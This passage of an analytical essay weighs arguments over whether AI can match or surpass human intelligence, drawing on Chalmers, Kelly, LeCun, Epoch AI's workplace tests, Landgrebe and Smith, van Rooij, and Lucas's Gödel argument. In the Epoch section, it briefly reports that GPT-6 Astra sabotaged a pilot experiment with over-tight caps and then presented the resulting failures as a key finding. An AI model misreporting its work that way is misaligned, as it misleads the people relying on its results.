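Pinker also compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. Anyone can define "superpower" as flight, X-ray vision and great strength, but no single physiology produces all three, and the machines that fly use different technology from those that take X-rays. Aaronson replied that this makes superintelligence unlikely rather than incoherent. He imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic asking why one device would ever send letters, play music, keep a calendar and do difficult sums. Such devices were hard to build, as the sceptic would have expected, but they now exist.

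Since 2022 the evidence has favoured Aaronson on this point. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (November 2026), the writer Ethan Mollick asked whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and answered "almost". AGI is artificial general intelligence, and "jagged" means that the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. His definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most whole jobs. Even so, a single model with that range is hard to reconcile with a forecast of separate gadgets.

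### Many dimensions

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence has no single scale, just as evolution has no ladder on which each species stands a rung above the last. Every living species has an equally long line of successful ancestors, and nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. By Kelly's account, a squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which people cannot do, though most of its other abilities are weaker than ours. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

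Yet Kelly also predicts that AI systems will exceed people in many dimensions but that "no one entity will do all we do better". Anyone could test this prediction by comparing an AI system with people at each thing people do. His denial that AI will surpass humans therefore makes sense only if such a comparison is meaningful.

His reason is that every design involves trade-offs. A Swiss Army knife does many jobs passably but none as well as a dedicated tool, and no industrial machine beats an average person at everything that person does. But the trade-off is between a general machine and a specialised one with the same resources. To surpass humans, a general machine only has to beat people, who may be far worse than the best specialised machine. In chess, for example, a general system could lose every game to the best program and still beat the world champion.

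In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel give a more careful version of the case against a single scale. They imagine someone listing every type of task, giving each a weight and combining a system's results into one score. One such model might put the system's intelligence at 3.56, but an equally plausible model would give a very different figure. They therefore treat general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment, which comes in degrees along a huge number of dimensions.

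Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns not found in people. Their main example is image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Researchers can make a classifier mislabel a picture by altering it in ways that no person would notice. Experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 showed that classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see, although some critics had taken the errors as proof that classifiers understand nothing. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel infer that neither a bizarre mistake nor a high IQ score shows how much general ability an AI system has.

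They also doubt that AI will ever outperform people at virtually everything, because they expect people to keep some strengths as long as AI's architecture differs from the brain's. This is the weakest step in their paper. A different architecture is a good reason to expect a different pattern of abilities, but that pattern doesn't determine their overall level. Suppose the best people score 10 on each of four abilities and an AI system scores 40, 25, 12 and 7. If each of the system's scores rises by 4, its lowest becomes 11, which puts it ahead on all four abilities even though the gaps between its scores haven't changed.

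### Whether people are general at all

Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, argues that even human intelligence isn't general. In podcast remarks reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that people think of themselves as general, but "it's simply an illusion". He said "we suck" at chess because the brain has too little memory to search through many lines of play.

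Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X in December 2025 that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. By generality he meant that a system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He called human brains and large AI models approximate Turing machines in this sense. He also found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all.

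In February 2026, LeCun and three co-authors responded with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), arguing that humans have neither kind of intelligence. Even if the brain is roughly equivalent to a Turing machine, which they doubt, a person with finite time, memory and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. In their view, people feel general because they cannot see their blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that beats him.

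Both sides are right on their own definitions, and neither definition separates people from machines. Consider a rule that takes 100 yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes-or-no answer. The full table of its answers has 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰, and most such rules have no pattern that would allow a shorter description. No brain or computer could learn one of them, so nothing is general in the sense that Goldfeder and colleagues have in mind. In Hassabis's sense, a person with unlimited paper and patience is general because they can carry out any program, but so is an old laptop with unlimited storage. Carrying out a program is also much easier than discovering which program solves a problem.

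The comparison premise does not require people to be general in either sense, because the tasks that matter are the ones people do. If evolution fitted people for a narrow range of work, machines have more scope to outperform them at other work. The tasks closest to what evolution favoured may then be the last at which machines surpass people. Goldfeder and colleagues mention Moravec's paradox, that chess is easier for computers than walking.

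Their proposed goal for AI research also relies on comparison. They define "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as intelligence that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills. Ranking systems this way can give a different order from ranking them by finished performance. Pinker pointed out in 2022 that the language model GPT-3 had trained on about 10,000 years' worth of continuous speech, whereas children speak fairly well after three years. A model can write better than a child and still learn far more slowly. When a job keeps changing, a slow learner will also do the job worse.

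### Replacing intelligence with G and H

Chalmers expected objections of this kind and rebuilt his argument, replacing intelligence with two capacities specific enough to compare between systems. G is a self-amplifying capacity, meaning that a system with more of it can build other systems with at least proportionately more of it. H is any ability people care about that is sure to rise if G rises far enough. For example, G might be programming ability and H some particular kind of reasoning.

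In his formal version, G′ is the highest level of G that a system can build into another system. G is self-amplifying, starting from people, if two conditions hold. First, people's G′ must exceed their G, so that they can build a system with more G than they have. Second, whenever one of the resulting systems has more G than another, its G′ must be greater by at least the same ratio.

Suppose people have a programming ability (G) of 1 and can build a system with 1.1. That system can build one with at least 1.21, the next can reach 1.331, and the forty-ninth generation has more than 100 times the programming ability of people. Reasoning ability (H) may rise much more slowly. Chalmers requires only that for any level of H, some level of G guarantees it. If a hundredfold gain in reasoning takes a thousandfold gain in programming, the seventy-third generation achieves it.

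This repair removes the need for a single scale but still makes several assumptions. It uses ratios, so "10 per cent better" has to mean something definite, which again raises the problem of arbitrary units. Chalmers conceded that his original argument would almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure of intelligence, perhaps a logarithmic one, and required only that the measure match intuitions reasonably well.

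G and H must also rise together in machines, where a link found among people may not hold. Chalmers thought that a measure of intelligence might correlate strongly with the capacity to calculate and only weakly with wisdom. He called the strength of such links an open question, but he required the link to hold only within some type of system that people can build. He also allowed that G may correlate with the ability to create systems that have H, rather than with H itself. For example, a brilliant programming system with no diplomatic skill might still write another system that has it.

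AI could surpass humans with much less than this. No explosion is needed, so G does not have to be self-amplifying, and H has to pass only the level of the most able people. Ratios are unnecessary because "better than the best person" requires an order but no units. However, Chalmers needed only one or a few interesting abilities to explode, while the five-premise argument requires nearly every cognitive ability to pass the human level.

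### One ability at a time

The simplest fix is to drop G as well and compare people with AI on each ability that matters. AI surpasses humans when it is ahead on nearly all of them. This kind of ranking is called a partial order. One mind ranks above another if it is at least as good at everything and better at something, and the two are unranked if each is better at something. A squirrel and a person remain unranked, consistent with Kelly's view, but a future machine could still rank above both.

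The choice of weights also matters much less if AI leads on all or nearly all abilities. Weights can change the ranking when each side leads on something, as rival AI models do now. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's capabilities index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but that Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering. Someone who cares only about software engineering would rank Fable above Astra. But if one system leads on every ability, it wins under every set of positive weights, so Model X and Model Y must agree. If it leads on nearly every ability, the weights can still change the result. For example, if AI leads by 10 points on nine abilities and trails by 10 on one, people win overall only if that one ability carries more than half the weight.

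Someone still has to choose which tasks to count. If multiplying five-digit numbers and multiplying six-digit numbers count as separate tasks, computers have been ahead on nearly all tasks for decades. One remedy is to list tasks people already do. Goldfeder and colleagues quote the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who proposed in 2005 that human-level systems should be able to perform "the tasks for which humans get paid". Paid work leaves out some of what people value, such as raising children, but nobody designed it to favour machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel share Dennett's worry that such standards are too centred on people, but human tasks are the obvious ones for asking whether AI will surpass humans.

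A harder problem is that people cannot always agree on who is better. Critics differ over which of two novelists is greater, and philosophers over who has the better theory of knowledge. If experts cannot rank the people, they may not be able to say whether a machine has passed them. For a few such abilities, the dispute might never be settled, but the premise could still hold because it requires only "nearly all". If most valuable work were like this, the premise would be in doubt.

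Another question is whether one system has to do everything. Goldfeder and colleagues think that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry, partly because they expect specialists to win in competition. But they are happy to combine specialists into larger systems. A thousand specialists behind one program that assigns the work are a single system if we judge the system by what it does. The hard part is assigning the work, because most jobs mix abilities. The program has to divide up each job, judge the pieces and notice when something has gone wrong.

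### Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work

Scores on separate abilities can therefore overstate how well a system does a whole job. Epoch AI tested this in November 2026 by giving tasks from its own work to six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which topped its index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

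An earlier round, which Epoch published in October and ran with older models, illustrates what goes wrong. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models were given 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders checked the output against a rubric listing what they would look for in an employee's work. A score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces if a person had submitted it.

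The models did better at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than at work that calls for judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it capped their output so tightly that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style and still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

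A careless junior researcher might make either of these mistakes, unlike the alien ones that Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe, such as taking a strawberry for a toy poodle. Mollick likewise found that the newest models' unevenness no longer consisted of simple errors, which made it harder to describe.

In another test, the firm Artificial Analysis gave models 91 tasks from simulated office projects that last several weeks. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5, an older model, passed more rubric items than any other model but met every requirement on only 3 per cent of the tasks.

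Simple arithmetic explains much of the gap between partial and complete success. If a task has 20 requirements and a model has an independent 90 per cent chance of meeting each one, it meets all 20 only 12 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent, it meets them all 82 per cent of the time. A modest improvement on each requirement can therefore make complete success much more common. Real requirements are not independent or equally hard, however. A score of 65 per cent may overstate how close AI is to meeting them all because, as Hong and colleagues warn, models may be meeting the easy ones first.

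None of this refutes the comparison premise, since Epoch had to hold the models to the same standard as its staff to conclude that they fell short. But the results count against treating a high benchmark score as proof that AI has reached the human level, because the models with the highest scores on the index failed too.

The results fit a delay better than a permanent barrier. Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks once AI can do them also tends to make the test understate progress, because the remaining tasks are mostly ones AI cannot do. In an earlier trial in February, AI failed every task that the Epoch researcher Anson Ho took from his own job, but he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

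A delay could still become permanent if some ability never reached the human level. The obstacle would then concern a different part of the argument. For example, engineers might be unable to reproduce something about brains, or might lack the money to fix the weakness. A machine could also fall short of "nearly all" if a remaining weakness affected enough of the items on the list. Never being able to recognise faces would affect only a few, but a machine that could not tell a finding from its own mistake would do worse than a good researcher at almost any kind of research, however well it could code.

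## Whether people can build a machine that matches the brain

Two main arguments support the equivalence premise, and neither relies on the track record of existing AI systems. The first is that engineers could copy a brain, and the second is that evolution made brains without any engineers.

### Copying a brain

Chalmers sets out the emulation argument in three steps:

1. The human brain is a machine.
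2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If people emulate it, there will be human-level AI.

If no defeater intervenes, people will use the capacity and human-level AI will exist.

A machine, in his sense, is a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. The body's other organs appear to be machines in this sense, and he sees no sign that the brain is an exception. Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to approximately reproduce its patterns of behaviour. He supports the second step by claiming that a computer can simulate the smallest physical processes to any degree of accuracy, and so can emulate any machine built from them. The third step follows from his behavioural standard, by which a system that behaves much as a person would is about as intelligent as a person.

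A critic can reject the first step by arguing that something non-physical in the mind affects what the brain does. Chalmers is sympathetic to some kinds of dualism but finds little evidence for this kind. He doesn't regard the matter as settled. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose deny that any ordinary computer could do what a mind does, but Penrose thinks the brain works by physical processes, so he can accept the first step.

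The second step is more open to objection. Arkady Plotnitsky, commenting on Chalmers's article, suggested that the brain may be too complex for anyone to emulate soon. Chalmers replied with what he admits are "seat-of-the-pants estimates". He expects good simulations of individual cells and their connections by the end of this century, and allows a second century for the rest of the brain's structure and a third for the body and its surroundings. Including a body and a world for it to live in also addresses Heylighen's objection. The five-premise argument has no deadline, so complexity is a problem for it only if people can never emulate the brain.

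Emulation is attractive because it needs little theory. Someone copying a brain has to know what its parts do and how they connect, but not why the whole is intelligent. They would still have to measure those parts and connections in a real brain, and Chalmers says little about how to do that.

### Repeating what evolution did

Chalmers's second argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do it, so can people. Human designers have foresight, which evolution lacks, so they should be able to do it much faster. Chalmers adds the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises to answer critics who suspect divine help or fantastic luck. Those critics then have to deny that evolution produced intelligence in that way.

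*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom 2012) distinguishes two ways to read this argument. One is that engineers might rerun evolution on computers, breeding programs and keeping the cleverest. The other is that evolution's success is only evidence that the problem is not extremely hard, so engineers can expect to solve it by some method of their own.

Rerunning evolution would take an enormous amount of computation. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the animals alive at any one time, mostly insects, have about 10²⁵ neurons between them. Simulating one neuron for one second with a simple model takes about 1,000 calculations. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would therefore take 10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹, or 10³⁷, calculations a second. Coarser and finer neuron models give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The fastest supercomputer of the time could do 10¹⁶, and they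 thought that even another century of growth at the usual rate would not close the gap. Engineers could need far less computation, since evolution was not directed at intelligence and much of it produced other traits, such as immune systems. But Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the requirement by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵. The argument is stronger on its second reading.

On either reading, it assumes that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce human-level intelligence. Suppose that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produces such intelligence. The inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence arose on almost every planet with life. So our own existence seems to be no evidence that intelligence is easy to produce.

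Whether our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily depends on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from the fact that one exists. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a coin toss. God creates ten people if a fair coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. You know this and find that you exist. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from the people who actually exist, which leaves heads and tails equally likely. Under the self-indication assumption, you should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, which makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads. In the case of evolution, self-sampling leaves in place the worry that our existence is no evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Self-indication almost removes that worry, because there should be vastly more observers like us if intelligence is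 easy to evolve.

Chalmers is "fairly sympathetic" to self-indication, but I would not want the equivalence premise to depend on it, because it lets us draw too strong a conclusion about the universe without observing it. As Shulman and Bostrom note, anyone who accepts self-indication and gives even a tiny probability to there being infinitely many observers like us has to conclude that there certainly are.

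His other response relies on animals. We were bound to find that intelligence had evolved among our own ancestors, but nothing guaranteed that we would find it anywhere else. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses still developed memory and tool use. So did crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago. One crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Shulman and Bostrom accept this as evidence that several of the steps towards intelligence were not very hard, but it cannot show that all of them were easy. These animals inherited their nervous systems from the same ancestor as we did, so the lucky step may have come before the lineages split. It may also have come afterwards, since no other lineage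 has reached the human level, though people may have prevented that by getting there first.

Chalmers concluded that the evolutionary argument should take second place to emulation, and this seems right. The emulation argument doesn't depend on how likely evolution was to produce a human brain, because there are now more than eight billion of them to study.

### Landgrebe and Smith on systems nobody can model

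The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith accept that the brain is entirely physical but deny that anyone can build a machine that matches it. They made the case in a 2022 book and defended it against critics in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, October 2026). They argue that computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models. They describe the brain as a complex system that keeps changing, exchanges energy with its surroundings, depends on context and has no fixed range of possible states. They claim that nobody can obtain an adequate model of such a system, so no computer, however fast, will reproduce its behaviour.

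They state the core of this argument in terms of ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average of one case over a long time equals the average of many cases at one time. Rolling a die is ergodic, because one person who rolls it ten thousand times will average about 3.5, and so will ten thousand people who roll once each.

Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble devised by the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. Across many players, the average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6)/2, or 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. But a typical player wins about half the rounds, and one win and one loss multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, which is a loss of about 5 per cent a round. If everyone starts with £100, after 100 rounds the expected wealth per player is about £13,000, while the typical player has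 52 pence. A few enormous winners raise the average, so it is a very poor guide to how any one player is likely to fare.

They argue that machine learning involves a similar mistake. A learning system adjusts itself until it makes few errors on its training data. Its low error rate will carry over to new data only if the new data come from the same probability distribution as the training data. Human behaviour and its surroundings keep changing, so the distribution a system meets in use is never the one it trained on, and good results in training don't guarantee good results in use.

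The gamble is an awkward example for Landgrebe and Smith, because it is non-ergodic and yet a few lines of arithmetic describe it completely. They anticipate this and say that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack recurrent patterns. But then the obstacle is the lack of patterns, since non-ergodicity alone is not enough. Human life is full of patterns, such as grammar that stays the same for generations and mistakes in arithmetic that people keep making. The lack of a guarantee also proves less than they need. A doctor who trained before a new disease appeared has no guarantee of treating it well, but may still do so. Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the brain's ability to respond adequately to such novelty without preparation, so by their own definition at least one physical system, the brain, has it.

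### Their reply to the appeal to physics

An obvious objection to Landgrebe and Smith is that a computer can simulate a brain if the physical Church–Turing thesis is true. They address Deutsch's version of the thesis, which relies on a universal quantum computer, and give three answers.

First, nobody has proved the thesis. This weakens any claim that emulation is certain to be possible, but it is no reason to think emulation is impossible.

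Their second, more original answer is that nobody can get the right equations and starting state for computing a brain's behaviour. They don't claim that the behaviour would be uncomputable if somebody had both. A simulation at the level of quantum physics would need the state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and of the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information.

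This argument is convincing against a particle-by-particle copy. But Chalmers asked only for enough detail to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour, and engineers predict the flow of water through a pipe without locating a single molecule. Landgrebe and Smith reply that intelligent behaviour needs the whole system, because intoxication or disease in part of it is enough to do harm. But coffee also changes the brain's chemistry, and people can still do long division after drinking it. Some details matter, but many evidently don't, and neuroscientists don't yet know which ones a copy could leave out.

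The third answer is that even a perfect simulation of one brain would follow just one course of events and could not forecast an open environment. But the person whose brain it is cannot forecast one either, and a copy of a good engineer only has to cope with the world as well as the engineer does.

### What the critics say

The computer scientist William Rapaport, Smith's colleague at the University at Buffalo, replied to their book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He says their claim that people "cannot" model complex systems could mean either that no known mathematics can do it or that no mathematics ever could. Their conclusion requires the second, but he finds that their evidence supports only the first. They offer no proof of the second comparable to the proof that no program can solve the halting problem. They do cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner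 Heisenberg as having ruled out the necessary revolution in mathematics, but Rapaport answers that physicists before Newton and Leibniz might have ruled out calculus.

He also objects that they set the standard too high. When they discuss self-driving cars, they ask for the reliability of a mathematical proof, which no human driver has. People act on partial and often mistaken models of the world, and a machine could do the same. The machine also doesn't have to match any particular brain. Human ability covers a range, and a machine only has to fall within that range to reach the human level.

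These replies show only that Landgrebe and Smith have not proved their conclusion. Rapaport doesn't claim that the replies show anyone can obtain a good enough model of a brain.

The most damaging answer is that AI may not need a model of the brain. Rapaport says that AI researchers mostly want a system that does what brains do, however it does it. Chalmers made a related point, that machine learning could take a quite different route from human intelligence. He was replying to the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, who thought that designing a superhuman mind would require complete self-knowledge. In machine learning, engineers choose a type of network and a procedure for reducing its errors, and the procedure sets the network's parameters. Language models came to write fluent English without anyone having to write equations for how a brain produces a sentence.

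Landgrebe and Smith can respond that a trained network is still a model, though of data instead of a brain. In their view, language models are partial models of a complex system and mostly get syntax right. Some defenders of neural networks cite a theorem that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired over a limited range of inputs. Landgrebe and Smith are right that the theorem does not show that training will find the right network, or that intelligent behaviour is a fixed function. The remaining question, how well learning systems handle situations unlike their training data, is largely one of fact.

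### Contaminated benchmarks

Landgrebe and Smith argue that rising benchmark scores are poor evidence on whether people can build a machine that matches the brain, mainly because of contamination. A test is contaminated when its questions or answers get into a model's training data, and it may then measure memory instead of ability.

Landgrebe and Smith's main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 programming problems from public software projects. Leading models had reached nearly 80 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a version that people had checked. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on Verified. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent of them. They also found that leading models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions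 from memory. Leading models scored roughly 23 per cent on a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, at its release, while comparable models scored over 70 per cent on Verified. SWE-bench Pro used private code to limit contamination, but Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that it was also designed to be harder, so contamination explains only part of the gap.

The audit found memorised solutions, which make a model look better than it is, but it also found that some of the flawed tests rejected working code, which makes a model look worse. The audit is a good reason to distrust the scores, but it doesn't show that the true ability is lower by any particular amount.

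Other tests have similar problems. In one study that Landgrebe and Smith cite, researchers hid a wrong option from a multiple-choice question and commercial models could guess it, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the question before. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects every kind of contamination. On Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith see these problems as examples of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

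They argue that no machine will ever have general intelligence, though they say that bad benchmarks do not prove this. They also concede that models keep improving, if more modestly, on tests that resist contamination. But they predict that machines will fail if testers keep renewing the questions and keep them out of the training data, because machines cannot cope with sequences of text that are absent from their training material.

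The prediction already looks wrong as a general claim, since AI systems have proved mathematical conjectures that were open for decades and cannot have copied those proofs from training data. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly reply that mathematics has fixed rules, so success there shows little about the shifting situations they have in mind. But they could then no longer attribute every impressive result to contamination, and their claim would cover only work in changing surroundings, where success on a long series of new tests could count against it.

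### A proof that learning from people is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five co-authors attack machine learning more directly. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists in principle. But they offer a proof that finding one by learning from human behaviour is intractable. A problem is intractable if a computer could solve it in principle but, as the problem grows, would need more time or memory than could ever be available.

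They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many error-free examples as she likes from a distribution, D, which pairs situations with the behaviours people might show in them. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her program can't exceed some maximum length, K, but she has a guarantee that a good enough program of that length exists.

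The standard for success is very low. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, and a person might show any of 10 in a given situation. A program choosing at random would pick a human-like one 1 per cent of the time. In general, if B is the set of possible behaviours and Bₛ is the set of human-like ones in situation s, chance is |Bₛ|/|B|. Ingenia's program has to beat chance by a margin, ε(n), where n measures how complex the situations are. The margin may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. She doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her probability of success also shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

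The proof works by contradiction and uses an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets examples of inputs with yes-or-no labels and must decide whether some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving it would yield fast methods for a huge family of problems that seem to have none. Most experts believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

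Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. We could give it the examples from the puzzle, treating inputs as situations and labels as behaviours. We would run it many times, test each resulting program on fresh examples and keep the best one. If that program clearly beat a coin toss, the first case would be true. Otherwise, the second would be. This would be a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, so if no such solution exists, Ingenia has no fast learning method.

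Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human until someone tests it properly. They draw the same conclusion about single abilities, such as language and reasoning, and about attempts to assemble a mind from separately learned parts.

In a published rebuttal, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto accepts most of the steps but points out that the meaning of D changes. D starts out as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it becomes any distribution from which a computer can efficiently draw examples. The puzzle's examples can come from any of these distributions, so the contradiction arises only if Ingenia's method works on all of them. A method that learned human behaviour but failed on the puzzle would not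 lead to a contradiction. The proof shows that no fast method can learn every pattern that a fast program could produce, and computer scientists have accepted something close to that since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy shows that the proof, if it worked, would also rule out things machines can already do. Its mathematics doesn't refer to people, so we could replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection, and conclude that no machine can learn to label them. Machines learned to do that in 2012. We could even conclude that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from light ones.

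Human behaviour has a lot of structure. For example, anyone predicting a chess player's next move can ignore every move the rules forbid. A learning method can exploit this structure through its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet had a bias suited to natural images. Children learn to behave like people within a couple of decades, from far messier data than Ingenia's, presumably because they inherit a brain with the right biases. Rapaport made a similar point in reply to Landgrebe and Smith: people can solve some versions of a problem that is intractable in general, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities.

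Someone might try to repair the proof by showing that human behaviour contains unlearnable patterns. People can follow almost any algorithm with pencil and paper, including ones that encrypt messages with a secret key. No machine could learn to predict the encrypted text without the key, but Guerzhoy doubts that this is an interesting failure. It also would not make machines less capable than people, since no person could predict the text without the key.

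The low standard for success creates another difficulty for van Rooij and colleagues. Almost every random string of 100 letters is gibberish, so a program that chose at random would almost never give a human-like reply, but language models routinely do. They can respond that intractability concerns how difficulty grows as situations become more complex, and that success in simple situations proves little. But van Rooij and colleagues also say that existing systems fail to meet even the low standard, which is hard to believe for ordinary conversation.

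Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the opposite. Perhaps nobody will ever find the biases that would let a machine learn everything people can do, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that human-level AI is inevitable. They are also right that anyone who calls it inevitable should give some reason to think there is a feasible way to build it. Brain emulation might be one, because someone copying a brain could look inside it, whereas Ingenia has only examples of what people do.

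## The argument from Gödel's theorem that minds are not machines

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that there is a program that behaves like a person. An older objection is that no such program exists. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of mathematical rules of a certain kind cannot prove some truths. Lucas and Penrose argue that people can recognise the truths such rules cannot prove, so no computer can do everything a human mind can do. If they are right, no ordinary computer could emulate a mathematician's brain, and the second step of Chalmers's emulation argument fails for such computers.

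### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof so exact that a computer could check every step. The standard example, Peano arithmetic, has axioms about adding and multiplying whole numbers. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that if any formal system F is consistent and strong enough for simple arithmetic, some true statement of arithmetic has no proof in F.

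Gödel's proof turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers. He gave every formula a code number. For example, if the symbol 0 had code 1 and the equals sign code 2, the formula 0 = 0 could have code 121. A proof is a list of formulas, so it also has a code, and checking a proof becomes a calculation. "Formula 121 has no proof in F" is then a statement of arithmetic that F can express.

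The next step is to build a sentence that refers to itself. Take the formula "if you fill the blank in formula number __ with that same number, the result has no proof in F". This formula has its own code number, say 5,000. Filling its blank with 5,000 produces a sentence, G, about the result of filling the blank in formula 5,000 with 5,000. That result is G itself, so G is true if and only if G has no proof in F.

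Suppose F proves G. F can check that proof by calculation, so F also proves that G has a proof, which is the negation of G. F is therefore inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true.

This reasoning is simple enough to carry out inside F, so F proves the conditional "if F is consistent, then G". If F also proved that it was consistent, it would prove G, which a consistent F cannot do. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

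Other systems may still prove what F cannot. Second-order arithmetic, which adds axioms about sets of numbers, proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Third-order arithmetic does the same for second-order arithmetic, and so on, but each system has its own Gödel sentence.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the theorem against the view that the mind is a machine. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

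1. A machine has a finite number of built-in assumptions and types of operation, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, it cannot produce the Gödel sentence of that system as true.
3. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true.
4. So the person can do something that the machine cannot, and the machine is not a complete model of the mind.

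Lucas compares the dispute to a game. A mechanist proposes a definite machine, and Lucas finds its Gödel sentence. Adding that sentence as an axiom makes a different machine, which has its own Gödel sentence. The mechanist could also add a procedure that keeps producing Gödel sentences, but the procedure is itself a finite rule, so the enlarged system still has a Gödel sentence. Letting the machine choose steps at random does not help either, because to reason properly it must choose among valid steps, and the types of valid step are still fixed.

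Turing had already considered such an argument in 1950. He observed that people often give wrong answers too, and that someone who outwits one machine has not outwitted all of them. Lucas replied that he was trying to show only that minds and machines differ, and he accepted that a machine might do better than a human mind "in nearly all respects". AI could therefore surpass humans even if Lucas is right, since his argument by itself shows only that people are better at one task, which few of them ever attempt.

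Lucas also allowed that engineers might one day build something so complex that nobody could explain it in terms of its parts, and that it might answer Gödel's question correctly. He would then say they had created a mind and not a machine. Someone who calls that system an AI can accept both the equivalence premise and everything Lucas says about machines.

### The step a machine can also take

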